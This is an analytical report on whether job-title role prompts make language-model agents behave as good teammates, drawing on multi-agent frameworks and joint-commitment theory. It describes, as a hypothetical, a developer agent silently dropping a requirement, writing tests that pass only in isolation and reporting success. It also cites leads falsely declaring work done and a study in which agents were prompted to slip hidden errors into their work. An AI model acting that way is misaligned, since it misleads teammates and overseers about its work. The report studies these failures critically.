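# Role prompts and teamwork in language-model agents

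## How language-model agents are given roles

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions as well as writing text. It can search files, edit code, run tests and use the results to decide what to do next. Developers often put several agents on one job and tell each of them, in a sentence or two, that it is the planner, the developer or the reviewer. The practice comes from human workplaces, where a job title implies duties that nobody writes down. For example, most people would expect a human code reviewer who discovers that the plan makes no sense to say so, even if the job description mentions only code. It is much less clear that the word "reviewer" in a prompt conveys the same expectation to an agent.

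### Models, prompts and harnesses

A language model continues a text one token (a short word or a piece of one) at a time. It retains nothing between calls. A chat seems to have a memory only because a program sends the earlier messages along with each new one. The context window is the limit on how much text a single call can take in. Text that the program leaves out has no effect on the answer.

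The model's input normally begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer writes and that providers train their models to follow. Messages from users or other agents come after it. A system prompt may run to many pages, and its shortest part is often the role title, a label such as "You are the reviewer".

On its own, a model can only produce text. To act, it writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names a command and its arguments. A surrounding program, called the harness, reads the request, runs the command and adds the result to the model's next input. The harness also builds the prompts, keeps track of state and repeats the loop until the task ends. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness, and defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effect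 and uses that feedback to adapt.

A rule for an agent can be written in the prompt or built into the harness, and the two are not equivalent. A reviewer agent whose prompt tells it not to edit files may still edit one, but it cannot do so if the harness gives it no editing tool.

### From one agent to a team

It is natural to picture a team of agents as several minds with different training. Usually there is one model. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDev*, a simulated software company, write the construction of two cooperating agents, an instructor I and an assistant A, like this:

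I = ρ(LLM, P_I), A = ρ(LLM, P_A)

Both agents use the same LLM, with two different system prompts, P_I and P_A. Role customization, written ρ, only gives the model its system prompt. After that, the agents diverge only because each accumulates different messages.

Commercial tools still work this way by default. Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool Claude Code describes "subagents", which are helpers that the main agent starts for side tasks. A subagent defined by a developer runs on the same model as the conversation that starts it, unless someone chooses another. It gets its own system prompt, a fresh context window, a task message written by the main agent and, usually, the project's standing instructions. It does not get the earlier conversation or the files the main agent has already read. Developers can also mix models, typically to send routine work to a cheaper one.

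A "reviewer" and a "developer" built on one model share the same training but differ in their prompts, their tools and the messages they see. This makes it harder to judge how well a title works. If the harness gives a reviewer only the finished code, the reviewer cannot object to a flaw in the specification, whatever its title.

### Where the job titles came from

This pattern emerged in the spring and summer of 2023. In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) wanted chat models to work through long tasks without a human steering them. In their standard example, a person supplies an idea (a stock-trading bot) and two roles (Python Programmer and Stock Trader). A third agent turns the idea into a specific task. The trader then gives instructions and the programmer responds to them until the trader declares the task done. Li and colleagues expected the agents to apply their "expertise and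 knowledge" to the common task. In their evaluations, both human judges and GPT-4 rated the results above gpt-3.5-turbo's single-shot answers.

In CAMEL's first trials, agents swapped roles, repeated instructions back, gave empty replies or exchanged messages without end. To prevent this, the CAMEL prompt forbids role flipping, specifies who instructs whom and how the conversation ends, and requires the assistant to decline honestly, with reasons, when it cannot carry out an instruction. Explicit instructions therefore accompanied the role title from the beginning, and the good ratings apply to the two together.

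*ChatDev* followed in July and simulated an entire company of agents. *Think-on-Process* (2024), a later system that builds on it, lists seven roles: three chief officers (executive, product and technology), a programmer, a reviewer, a designer and a tester. Work proceeds through design, coding and testing, and each subtask pairs two agents, such as a reviewer and a programmer, who talk until they agree. Because context windows were short, the agents pass only the agreed solution to the next phase, not the discussion behind it. Qian and colleagues also found that vague instructions led to incomplete or unusable code, so they added a step in which the assistant asks for missing details, such as the exact name of a software library, before it answers.

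A month later, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) stated the hope for roles most explicitly, in *MetaGPT*. They gave five agents the titles of Product Manager, Architect, Project Manager, Engineer and QA Engineer, each with a goal and constraints, and wrote the working procedures of a software firm into the prompts. They hoped that agents with "human-like domain expertise" would check intermediate results and so reduce errors. On two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, they reported single-attempt success rates of 85.9% and 87.7%, and on HumanEval the system with GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

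But Hong and colleagues found that their first versions overlooked errors during review, which they attributed to hallucination, the tendency of models to produce plausible falsehoods. They then had the Engineer write and run tests and repair the code, for up to three rounds, which raised the MBPP score by 5.4 percentage points. This is an early example of a pattern in which a mechanism, here running tests, compensates for a role that does not check well enough.

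*MetaGPT* also limited what its agents could respond to. Instead of chatting, each agent publishes documents to a common pool and subscribes to the kinds that concern its role. According to *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), which reran the original release as a baseline, each role watches a fixed set of message types and acts only when one of them arrives. No agent would act on a warning that fit none of the watched types.

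Two early papers tested how much the titles contributed by removing roles. When Qian and colleagues removed the roles from every agent's system prompt, software quality dropped substantially, so the role text did matter. Hong and colleagues varied which roles were present in *MetaGPT*, but removing an agent from that system also removes its step of the work, so the test does not isolate the effect of the title. Neither test shows whether an agent did something for its teammates that its prompt had not asked for. Comparisons between whole systems show that using several roles does not guarantee a large improvement over a single agent. On Qian and colleagues' combined measure of quality, *MetaGPT*, with five titles, scored 0.15, hardly more than the 0.14 of GPT-Engineer, a single agent, while *ChatDev* scored 0.40. Qian and colleagues were grading their own system, *ChatDev*, on their own measure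 with models of that period, so I would not rely on the ranking.

Later systems still gave agents job titles. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023) reused the CAMEL prompts to give social roles to several gpt-3.5-turbo agents. *AgileCoder* (2024) added a Scrum Master, who in human teams looks after the working process, and *CodeAgent* (2024) assigned code review to a CEO, a CPO, a CTO, a reviewer and a coder. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, lists the approach as a standard design pattern called *Role-based Cooperation* and counts accountability among its benefits, because roles make clear which agent is responsible for what. That may well help a person who reads the logs afterwards, but it doesn't show that the agent behaves any more responsibly.

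### How developers set up teams in 2026

Job titles remain in use. In CrewAI, a widely used framework for agent teams, developers give every agent a role, a goal and a backstory. CrewAI's *Agents* suggests thinking of an agent as a "specialized team member" with skills, expertise and responsibilities, and its *Crafting Effective Agents* recommends roles that match real professions. The same guide tells developers to spend 80% of their effort on designing tasks and 20% on defining agents, on the grounds that even a perfectly defined agent will fail at a badly described task. CrewAI offers no measurements to support this split, but the advice is notable because the company's product centres on roles.

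The large laboratories have built more of the division of roles into software. The sample definition of a reviewer in Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* has a title and one sentence of instruction below a separate list of tools, which let the reviewer read and search files but not change them. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes Claude Code's experimental "agent team" mode, which is off by default. One session acts as lead and starts the others. Teammates take work from a shared task list and can write to each other's mailboxes by name. The lead's conversation does not carry over to them, so the lead has to include whatever they need in the message that starts them.

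Anthropic warns in the guide that teammates may stop after an error instead of recovering. They sometimes fail to mark a finished task as complete, which blocks anyone who depends on it, and the lead may declare the team finished while tasks remain open. Anthropic doesn't report how often these failures happen, so they are cautions rather than findings. All of them would also be lapses in teamwork among people. Anthropic suggests fixing them with a message from the user or a script that prevents a task from closing until some condition holds.

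A familiar word like "approval" can mean something very different here than in a workplace. When a teammate has to plan before it builds, it sends the lead a request for approval. The software grants the request immediately, without the lead reviewing the plan. Someone who saw only the log would find a plan, a request and an approval, and might conclude that one agent had supervised another.

OpenAI made subagents generally available in Codex, its coding tool, in March 2026. In a blog post, *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, Willison found them very similar to Claude Code's. The sample reviewer in OpenAI's *Subagents* is first told to review code "like an owner", which appeals to a kind of care that nobody spells out, though a list of priorities follows. But OpenAI also recommends making custom agents "narrow and opinionated", with instructions that keep them from "drifting into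 adjacent work". That is sensible if the worry is that an agent will rewrite half the project, but less helpful when the adjacent work is a teammate's mistake.

### A specification that contradicts itself

Suppose a planner, a developer and a reviewer, all running on the same model, receive a specification for a small service that stores customers' notes. Under requirement 4, the service must delete every copy of a customer's notes within 30 days of the customer closing their account. Under requirement 11, a customer who comes back within 90 days must get all their notes back. No program can satisfy both requirements, because a customer who returns on day 60 must get back notes that the service had to delete by day 30.

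The planner puts deletion and restoration into separate tasks and passes them on. The developer is the first to notice, halfway through the restore function. ("Notice" need mean no more than that the text it generates mentions the conflict, possibly in working notes that no other agent receives.)

A good colleague in the developer's place would stop work on the two affected tasks, tell the others which lines conflict and ask which to follow. The planner would then ask the customer, since nobody on the team has the authority to decide how long to keep people's data, and would hold back anything that depends on the answer. The reviewer would refuse to approve a version in which one requirement had been dropped without notice. Even without a warning, a careful reviewer would find the conflict by comparing the code with the whole specification.

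An agent with the title "developer" is supposed to write software. Here it can do that by building requirement 4 and leaving out 11, or by keeping a hidden archive and treating "every copy" as a figure of speech. It can also write both functions and test each one separately, restoring an account on day 10 and confirming deletion on day 31. Both tests pass, and the work looks complete. All of these count as developing software, but a person who did any of them without telling anyone would be a poor teammate.

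There is a decent argument that the title "developer" might be enough to make a model raise such conflicts. Models learn from human writing, which includes bug reports and review threads where developers raise them, so the title could call up that conduct along with the vocabulary. But it could also call up only the vocabulary, and the same writing records plenty of developers who shipped the software without mentioning the conflicts. I don't think reasoning alone can settle this.

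The claim to test is that a title brings unstated duties with it. Let D be some act that a good team member owes the others and that no line of the prompt mentions, such as sending the warning about requirements 4 and 11. (Theories of joint commitment, a shared goal that no member may drop without making sure the others know, supply a list of such acts.) The claim is then

P(D | title, everything else) > P(D | no title, everything else)

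where "everything else" covers the model, the messages it receives, its tools and the rest of its instructions. Role prompts can change tone, vocabulary and output format without making this inequality true. An agent with the title of reviewer may return tidy comments with severity ratings and still approve the notes service.

In practice, it is hard to separate the effect of a role's name from the effects of the other instructions and information an agent receives. If the developer agent warns that a requirement cannot be met, but its prompt also contains the sentence "report any requirement that cannot be met", that sentence may be the entire cause of the warning. If the harness sends the reviewer agent every draft together with the full specification, the reviewer may object more because it has those documents than because it is called a reviewer.

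## What members of a team owe one another

Testing whether a title brings unstated duties requires knowing what those duties are and why each counts as a duty. Philosophers and computer scientists worked on both questions around 1990. They wanted to know what people do when they act together, and whether programs and robots could do it too.

### Why a convoy is more than traffic

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) opens by comparing ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in ordinary traffic move at the same time and coordinate by following road signs, but only the convoy drivers are a team, and the difference shows when something goes wrong.

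In their example, one driver, A, leads the way and another, B, follows until he knows how to get home. Suppose that each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and that both know this. These intentions are not enough to keep them together. If A realises on the way that he has no idea where B lives, he no longer has a reason to lead, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off. If B recognises the road, he can pull over to enjoy the scenery without letting A know why.

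The arrangement can also fail when neither of these things happens, because each driver knows that they might. B may see A make a turn, wrongly conclude that A is lost, and find another way home. A may see B stop with engine trouble, think that B now knows the way, and drive on. Even if A would wait, B may be afraid to stop because he cannot be sure how A will interpret it. Levesque and colleagues conclude that individual intentions are not enough to make a convoy.

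In a real convoy, the drivers understand that neither will leave without signalling. Until driver B signals, driver A can assume that B is still behind him and needs him. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, describe this as a trade in which members accept the overhead of acting jointly and in return share the load in a way that withstands certain failures and misunderstandings.

### Weak goals and joint persistent goals

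The formal definition starts from a single agent. An agent has a persistent goal p if it believes p is not yet true, wants p to become true, and keeps wanting it until it believes p is true or never will be. The agent may also have a reason q for pursuing p, and can drop the goal if it comes to believe q no longer holds.

The obvious definition of a team's goal, which treats the team as one large agent and replaces belief with mutual belief, fails. (Two people mutually believe something when each believes it, each believes that the other does, and so on without end.) Under this definition, the members must all want p until they mutually believe that p has been achieved or is impossible. But a rational agent cannot pursue what it believes will never happen, so a member who privately discovers that p is impossible stops wanting p before the members mutually believe this. The definition then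 implies that they never had a joint goal in the first place. Levesque and colleagues credit Henry Kautz with noticing this problem.

The repair is to ask for something weaker from each member. A member has a weak goal p if one of the following holds:

- It does not believe that p is true, and it wants p to become true.
- It believes that p is true, and it wants the team to mutually believe this.
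- It believes that p can never be true, and it wants the team to mutually believe this.

A joint persistent goal then has three parts, here in slightly simplified notation:

JPG(p) = MB(¬p) ∧ MG(p) ∧ [WMG(p) until MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p) ∨ MB(¬q)]

MB stands for mutual belief among the members, and □¬p for "p will never be true". MG(p) means they mutually believe that they all want p, and WMG(p) means they mutually believe that each has p as a weak goal. In words, the members mutually believe that p is not yet true and that they all want it, and each keeps at least the weak goal until they mutually believe that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, Tambe's 1997 article about simulated helicopter pilots, restates the definition for teams of any size. Its version of the weak goal, called a weak achievement goal, also covers a member that privately finds p irrelevant.

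### Why the developer has to tell the others

In the running example, let p be "the notes service meets all of its requirements", and let q be the customer's wish for such a service. Suppose for the moment that the planner, the developer and the reviewer have p as a joint persistent goal. Halfway through writing the restore function, the developer comes to believe that requirements 4 and 11 contradict each other, and that p is therefore impossible. The developer's duty to tell the other two follows in a few steps.

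1. Levesque and colleagues assume that an agent's goals are consistent with its beliefs, so the developer can no longer want p. Strictly speaking, the joint persistent goal ends at this point, since one member has given p up.
2. The weak goals continue. They last until the team mutually believes that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, and so far only the developer knows anything.
3. The developer therefore still has a weak goal, and one of the cases in its definition must apply.
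4. The developer no longer wants p, does not believe that p is achieved, and has no reason to think that the customer has lost interest.
5. Only one case remains, in which the developer wants the whole team to believe that p is impossible.
6. This new goal lasts until the team does believe it. Agents that cannot observe the same evidence together will normally have to send a message.

The developer has fulfilled the duty only when the others know. A remark in working notes that no other agent receives is not enough, and neither is a message that the planner never reads. A developer that builds requirement 4, leaves out 11 and reports success has replaced p with an easier goal that nobody else agreed to. If the customer removed the problem by withdrawing requirement 11, the team could drop the old goal, but again only once everybody knew.

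Levesque and colleagues argue that it is rational for the reviewer to keep working towards a goal that it half suspects is hopeless, for two reasons. The reviewer can count on a teammate to tell it if the work is futile, and a team whose members quit at the first suspicion would never finish anything difficult. The argument depends entirely on the teammate speaking up, so a developer that says nothing takes away the reviewer's reason for carrying on.

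Levesque and colleagues assume in their derivation that agents know their own beliefs and goals perfectly, that an agent which once thinks p impossible never changes its mind, and that the team can always reach mutual belief in the end. None of these idealisations is safe to assume of a language model. It can write in its notes that two requirements conflict, which may itself be wrong, and then a few steps later produce code as if they did not.

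A more basic limitation is that the argument assumes a joint persistent goal, and three system prompts with job titles do not guarantee one. If the developer agent says nothing, its silence is evidence that it was not acting as a party to a joint commitment, but does not refute the theory. The definition is therefore useful as a test of whether agents are acting on a joint commitment.

### Other accounts of the duty

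Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus base their theory of SharedPlans on a different attitude, which they call "intending that". An agent ordinarily intends to do something itself, but it can also intend that a teammate or the whole group succeed. In Tambe's summary, a group has a full SharedPlan when its members mutually believe that they all intend that the group do the task, and they agree on a recipe, meaning a set of steps. For each step, some member or subgroup must have its own plan. The other members must intend that this plan work, but they need not know its details. Most groups have only a partial plan and fill in the rest as they go.

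The shared recipe matters because, as Nick Jennings observed, two agents with the same goal can still choose methods that cancel each other out. For example, a planner and a developer could both want the notes service to work, yet the planner might try to satisfy requirement 11 with a hidden archive while the developer purges every archive to satisfy requirement 4.

In SharedPlans, an agent shares information because it will help. Tambe gives the example of a member who learns that the team has completed one step. If the member intends that the team carry out the next step, and the team cannot do so until everyone knows the last one is over, the member has a reason to tell them. The same reasoning covers information that doesn't affect whether the team should still pursue the goal. If the developer's deletion job runs at midnight and the reviewer's test runs at noon, the project is in no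 danger, but the reviewer still needs to know the schedule.

In a 1992 paper, the philosopher Michael Bratman says that shared cooperative activity requires mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Each participant adjusts to what the other intends and does, and is prepared to help the other do their part. Two singers who keep time in a duet don't meet this standard if either would let the other stumble rather than help. Similarly, a reviewer agent that reads every draft but wouldn't help a struggling developer is responsive but not supportive.

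Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, thinks accounts like these leave something out. If two people are walking together and one draws ahead without a word, the other is entitled to object. Gilbert thinks this is because they are jointly committed, and neither person can end a joint commitment alone. If one wants to turn back, they need the other's agreement, even if both would have been just as happy staying at home.

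These accounts disagree about the source of the duty. Levesque and colleagues build it into the definition of joint commitment, so an agent without the goal of informing the others was never jointly committed. Grosz and Kraus derive it from the members' wish for the group to succeed. Bratman allows that partners usually have obligations to each other, but he thinks people can share an intention without them. He explains these obligations by ordinary moral principles, such as those about expectations one has deliberately raised. Gilbert holds that the obligation comes with the joint commitment itself and is owed to the other parties, who may demand that a member honour it.

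The disagreement would matter most if the news could no longer help anyone. On Tambe's reading of SharedPlans, a member would then need some further aim to have a reason to speak, while Gilbert's walker would still owe it to the other walker to speak. The developer's case is easier because telling the planner about the discovery saves work and prevents a false delivery, so all of the accounts give the developer some reason to speak.

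None of the accounts bases the duty on a job title. It belongs to anyone who takes part in the joint activity, and a tester who found the contradiction would owe the same message as a developer. This is awkward for the idea that a role prompt produces teamwork. "You are the developer" describes a share of the work and does not mention a team or a common goal, which are where all of these theories locate the duty. (The model might of course infer the rest.)

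### From theory to running agents

Tambe and his colleagues first built agents without such a theory, to pilot simulated helicopters in military training exercises. They gave the agents a separate coordination plan for each situation they could foresee. In demonstrations in 1995 and 1996, a commander broke off an engagement and flew home without telling its company. A scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report. One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, so the company planned a detour around a threat that no longer existed. Another company ran out of ammunition and did not recognize that the mission was over. The developers added plans for particular failures, but new failures kept appearing.

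Tambe's alternative was STEAM (a Shell for Teamwork), a set of 283 general rules based on joint intentions, with some ideas from SharedPlans. Before a team task begins, the leader broadcasts a request and each member confirms. If the confirmations don't arrive in time, the leader repeats the request. An agent can then end the task only by updating the team's shared record, usually with a broadcast. For example, a pilot that spots a tank on the route announces that the flight plan is no longer achievable, rather than swerving away on its own. It also gives the tank's position, because the next task, evasion, depends on it.

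STEAM agents also keep track of whether their teammates can still do their parts. The designer specifies how the roles combine. A task that needs both the scouts and the rest of the company becomes unachievable if the scouts are lost, but losing one pilot is not critical when any of several would do. When the agents infer that the loss of a role has made a task unachievable, they start a joint repair. Another agent or subteam can take over the missing role if it has the ability and no critical commitment elsewhere, and it announces the change to everyone. If nobody can, the team gives up the task together and returns to base.

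In STEAM, an early system, teamwork came from general rules, not from roles. A role is a share of the task, while the duties to announce, monitor and repair apply to every agent, including the scout and the commander. This report calls those rules a protocol. Software enforces part of it by preventing agents from ending a team task without announcing it.

Telling everyone everything would be expensive, and in a hostile environment dangerous. STEAM therefore weighs each message. Let τ be the chance that teammates do not already know a fact, C_mt the cost of miscoordination if they don't, and C_c the cost of communicating. If ending the task properly is worth B to the team, silence has an expected value of B − τ·C_mt, while a message that reliably arrives gives B − C_c. The agent should send the message when

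τ·C_mt > C_c

Suppose the developer of the notes service thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the others have missed the contradiction. If they have, the team will waste 50 minutes of work. The expected loss from silence is 0.8 × 50 = 40 minutes, and a message takes only 2 minutes to write and read, so the developer should send one. If the developer had only renamed a variable, with a 0.05 chance that the others had missed the change and 10 minutes at stake, the expected loss would be half a minute, which is less time than the message would take.

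Tambe also considers an agent that is unsure whether the problem is real. Let δ be the probability that it is, and C_n the nuisance cost of a false alarm that stops the team's work. The agent should announce that the task is over only if

δ·τ·C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ)·C_n

If the developer is only 30% sure of the contradiction and a false alarm would waste 20 minutes, the left side is 0.3 × 0.8 × 50 = 12 and the right side is 2 + 0.7 × 20 = 16, so the developer should not declare the project impossible. But STEAM also has a milder message, which reports a threat to the goal without ending the task. This warning carries no penalty for a false alarm, though it helps the team somewhat less than a definite announcement. If that difference is worth 5 minutes, the team loses at most 7 minutes by using the warning, against an expected loss of 12 from silence, so the developer should send it. An agent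 in doubt should therefore usually say something like "these two lines may conflict" rather than stay silent.

The decision to speak depends on the estimate of τ, and STEAM's way of estimating it would be risky for language-model agents. STEAM assumes that teammates have identical senses, so whatever one agent can see, others at the same place can see too. But an agent can fail to notice a contradiction in its input, so the assumption can fail even for three agents that are built on one model and have all received the specification. A developer that reasoned "they have the same document" would set τ near zero and keep quiet about a contradiction the others might have missed.

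Tambe compared teams that used the rule with "cautious" teams, which always communicated, and "reckless" ones, which spoke only when the stakes were high. The cautious teams sent 10 to 20 times as many messages for the same missions. In the attack missions, the reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position because nobody had sent an important message. But a team that hardly communicates can look the most efficient when a mission runs smoothly. In one transport mission, the reckless team succeeded with just one or two messages, far fewer than the team that followed the rule. When Tambe changed the scenario so that the transports arrived late, the reckless team went wrong, while the team that followed the rule coped.

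The evidence for STEAM has limits. Tambe evaluated his own system in simulators, the developers set the costs by hand, and the probabilities were only "low", "medium" or "high". He reports that STEAM handled all nine failures he lists from the earlier version, and that expert human pilots judged the teams favourably in about ten exercises, but he gives no success rates over repeated missions. The reuse of STEAM's rules is better documented. All 283 carried over from the attack helicopters to the transport helicopters with no new coordination rules, but only 38% carried over to simulated football, where agents often could not tell when a teammate had failed.

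### What good human teams do

Psychologists came to a similar set of duties by studying which teams perform well. In *Is there a “Big Five” in Teamwork?*, Salas, Sims and Burke (2005) reviewed two decades of research containing more than 138 models of team effectiveness. They reduced teamwork to five components: leadership, mutual performance monitoring, backup behaviour, adaptability and team orientation (a preference for working with others and taking their input seriously). Shared mental models, mutual trust and closed-loop communication support these five. Salas and colleagues proposed many of the links between these components and mechanisms for others to test, so the model is better as a guide to what to look for than as a set of established effects.

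Mutual performance monitoring means keeping track of teammates' work while doing one's own, to catch mistakes before or soon after they happen. On an assembly line, a worker does this by inspecting the part that arrives from the previous station. This duty is stronger than the one derived from the joint persistent goal, which requires a member to pass on what it discovers but not to go looking. Tambe had already concluded that joint commitments give agents reason to watch for conditions that would end the task.

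Backup behaviour may consist of advising a teammate, helping with the work or taking it over. *On Acting Together* derives something similar from the logic of joint intention. Both agents are committed to getting the whole action done, so one that has finished its part but sees the other in difficulty will want to redo its own part if success requires it. An agent that rewrites a teammate's perfectly good code is not providing backup, because the teammate didn't need help. Salas and colleagues cite work by Porter and others suggesting that unneeded help can make the team worse off, because the helper neglects other tasks.

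Both duties depend on knowing what the teammate is supposed to do. Salas and colleagues argue that monitoring is ineffective without a shared understanding of the task and each member's responsibilities. A reviewer agent that never receives the specification lacks that understanding.

In closed-loop communication, the sender gives a message, the receiver interprets and acknowledges it, and the sender checks that the receiver understood it as intended. This can substitute in practice for mutual belief, which is hard to guarantee when messages can get lost. In the notes example, the developer reports the contradiction, the planner replies that it has put the restore task on hold, and the developer points out that the deletion task has to wait as well. If the planner had replied only "thanks", the developer would not have known to correct the misunderstanding.

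Monitoring is hard to measure in people because it leaves few outward signs. Salas and colleagues note that if nobody makes a mistake, there is no accepted way to tell whether anyone was watching. With agents, a researcher can check the logs to see whether the reviewer opened the developer's file. But the reviewer may open the file without checking it, so a convincing test still needs a real error for the reviewer to find. Tambe's late transports similarly revealed a weakness that an easy mission had hidden.

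### Duties that an observer can check

Much of this theory is about beliefs and intentions, and it is controversial whether language models have either. Researchers can test teamwork without settling that question. The theory predicts that a committed member who finds proof that the goal is impossible will try to make sure the others know, so a researcher can put such proof in an agent's input and see whether the agent sends a message. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses "understands", when applied to an agent, to mean only the representations it maintains and the actions it produces. Research on human teams also relies on outward signs. For example, De Luca, Varni and Passerini (2025), in *Boosting Team Modeling through Tempo-Relational Representation Learning*, train neural networks to predict components of the Salas model from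 recorded behaviour.

Such a test shows what an agent did and not why, so a test of the title alone has to leave duty instructions out of the prompt. With that precaution, the theories and the research on human teams give five duties to look for:

- Monitor teammates' work. The reviewer compares the code with the specification while the developer is still building, and does not rely on the developer's summary.
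- Correct or back up a teammate that is failing. If the developer's restore function keeps crashing, another agent points out the cause, helps to fix it or takes the function over.
- Share the information that others need. The developer tells the reviewer that deletion runs at midnight, without waiting for a question.
- Keep agreements, or renegotiate them openly. A planner that has promised to hold the restore task does not release it again without telling the developer.
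- Report impossibility. Whoever finds that requirements 4 and 11 cannot both hold tells the rest of the team, and makes sure that the message has arrived.

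## Titles, duty instructions, protocols and permissions

"Giving an agent a role" can mean several things, so anyone testing whether a role produces these five duties has to define the phrase first. Van Duijn and colleagues describe studies in which each agent's role takes "the form of a persona, objective, and interaction protocol". *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, defines role allocation as assigning tasks and clarifying responsibilities. Both descriptions involve much more than giving the agent a name.

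The phrase mixes up four layers:

- A **role title** adds a few words to the system prompt and can only influence what the model writes. It fails if the model picks up a reviewer's tone without doing a reviewer's work.
- A **duty instruction** is also just text, but it names the act, as in "report any requirement that cannot be met". The model may overlook it, apply it too literally or lose track of it in a long conversation.
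- A **protocol** fixes who tells whom what, and when. In a prompt, it has the same weaknesses as any other instruction. In the harness, it delivers messages whatever the model would have chosen to do. It fails when something important fits none of the messages it allows.
- An **enforced permission** sits in the harness and need not appear in the prompt at all. It can make an act impossible, but it can't make an agent do anything. A reviewer agent with access to the specification may never open it.

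In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewrote agents' prompts so that each agent kept its function but slipped hidden errors into its work. On GPT-3.5, these agents gradually lost track of the instruction as teammates asked them for corrections. On GPT-4o they followed it better, and the average loss in team performance rose from 11.4 to 18.2 points. A few added sentences reversed what the agents did without changing their jobs, so an agent's title is little help in predicting its conduct unless one also knows the rest of the prompt.

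### What the CAMEL prompt orders

Huang and colleagues reproduce the prompts they used for CAMEL, the two-agent system from 2023. The assistant's prompt opens with "Never forget you are a", followed by a title such as Computer Programmer, and continues with "We share a common interest in collaborating to successfully complete a task." A later sentence is "You must decline my instruction honestly if you cannot perform the instruction". The reasons can be physical, moral, legal or a lack of capability, and the assistant must explain them.

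The job title only fills a slot in CAMEL's prompt template. A programmer, a mathematician and a translator all receive the same instruction to decline, so a programmer agent's refusal is not evidence about the title's effect. The prompt also states a common goal, which theories of joint commitment require and a job title alone does not provide.

The rest of the prompt is mostly protocol. The other agent, called the user, must give one instruction at a time in one of two formats, without adding anything else or asking questions. It ends the conversation with a fixed phrase, which it may use only when the task is solved.

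Suppose the planner of the notes service worked under the user's rules and detected that requirements 4 and 11 conflict. It could only issue another instruction or falsely declare the task done, because the rules give it no way to report that the task makes no sense.

The programmer has permission to decline, but every reply must start with "Solution" and, in the coding version, contain Python code. A model might fit a refusal into that format. It might also send code that follows the format but neglects the duty. Once the user declares the task done, the programmer must copy out its last code unchanged, so it can't correct an error it notices then.

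### Written procedures and numbered agents

MetaGPT, the simulated software firm, combines all four layers. Its prompts give each agent a title and a goal, and standard operating procedures specify which document each role must produce. For example, the Architect turns the product requirements into lists of files, data structures and interface definitions. An agent starts work only after receiving every document it depends on. Roles also have different tools, such as web search for the Product Manager and code execution for the Engineer.

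In the version that Huang and colleagues adapted for their experiments, the engineer's and reviewer's prompts begin with the same sentence, which describes the agent as an expert in some subject with some goal. The reviewer's prompt differs in having a checklist of six questions and a verdict of LGTM or LBTM ("looks good to me" or "looks bad to me"). One question is about missing edge cases, so a reviewer that finds one may be following the checklist rather than inferring a duty from its title. On the notes service, the checklist would lead the reviewer to compare the code with the requirements. But if the code falls short, the reviewer has to say "how to achieve it", which assumes that the requirements can be met.

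Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed titles altogether in *SILO-BENCH*, which splits the data for algorithmic problems among 2 to 100 agents so that no agent can solve a problem alone. Each prompt begins "You are Agent", followed by a number, and then gives the task, the agent's share of the data, the communication protocol and the available commands. They reject prompts that say "You are the leader" and then list numbered steps, arguing that job titles make it hard to isolate what the communication arrangement contributes.

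Twenty agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 divided the work of finding the largest number in their combined data. Nearly all the messages went to Agent 0, which collected the results although nobody had made it coordinator. The number 0 may have acted as a weak title.

The SILO-BENCH prompt also states that no single agent has enough information. Liu and colleagues included this statement to stop agents from answering too early, but agents still did so in 37% of the classified runs. One submitted an answer after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. The statement doesn't tell agents to wait, so a duty instruction that did might have worked better. The harness made the mistake worse, because an agent that has submitted receives no more messages and can no longer help its teammates.

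Liu and colleagues implemented each protocol as a set of commands, so they could change the protocol without changing the model or the tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 40% of cases with broadcast messages and 32% with shared files. GPT-OSS-120B did best with messages to individual agents, succeeding in 20% of cases, compared with 14% with broadcasts. Job titles could not have caused any of these differences, though the small ones mean little because each configuration was run only once. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) likewise attributes 44% of the variation in quality among capable models to the choice of protocol.

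### An older idea of a role

Software engineers had a richer notion of a role long before language models. In *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design*, Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny set out the method that became known as Gaia, which defines a role by its responsibilities, permissions and protocols. *Agent-Oriented Software Construction*, a short summary of the method, also lists activities, the computations an agent performs.

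Their example is a CoffeeFiller, which keeps a coffee pot full for a group of workers. It may read which machine to fill and whether the machine is empty, and may change the record of the coffee stock. Its responsibilities come in two kinds. Liveness responsibilities say what must happen:

CoffeeFiller = (Fill · InformWorkers · CheckStock · AwaitEmpty)^ω

The dots mean "followed by", and ω means that the cycle repeats forever. Safety responsibilities are conditions that must always hold, in this case coffeeStock > 0. One step in the formula is to tell the workers about fresh coffee. Wooldridge and colleagues did not expect anyone to infer this duty from the words "coffee filler", and nobody would do so reliably.

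A reviewer for the notes service might look like this:

Reviewer = (AwaitDraft · ReadSpecification · CompareDraft · SendVerdict)^ω

The reviewer role's safety condition would be that no approved draft violates a requirement. Requirements 4 and 11 contradict each other, so every draft violates at least one of them, and a reviewer that performed the role perfectly would reject drafts forever. The role needs another step, such as ReportConflict, which it has only if the designer thought of it. Tambe's helicopter developers had the same problem when they wrote a separate plan for each failure they could foresee.

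Gaia also assumes that agents are willing to cooperate. Wooldridge and colleagues exclude systems in which agents might truly be in conflict, and APICe's *Gaia* notes that the original method assumes benevolent agents predisposed to collaborate. A Gaia role specifies what such agents should do and was never meant to make them cooperative.

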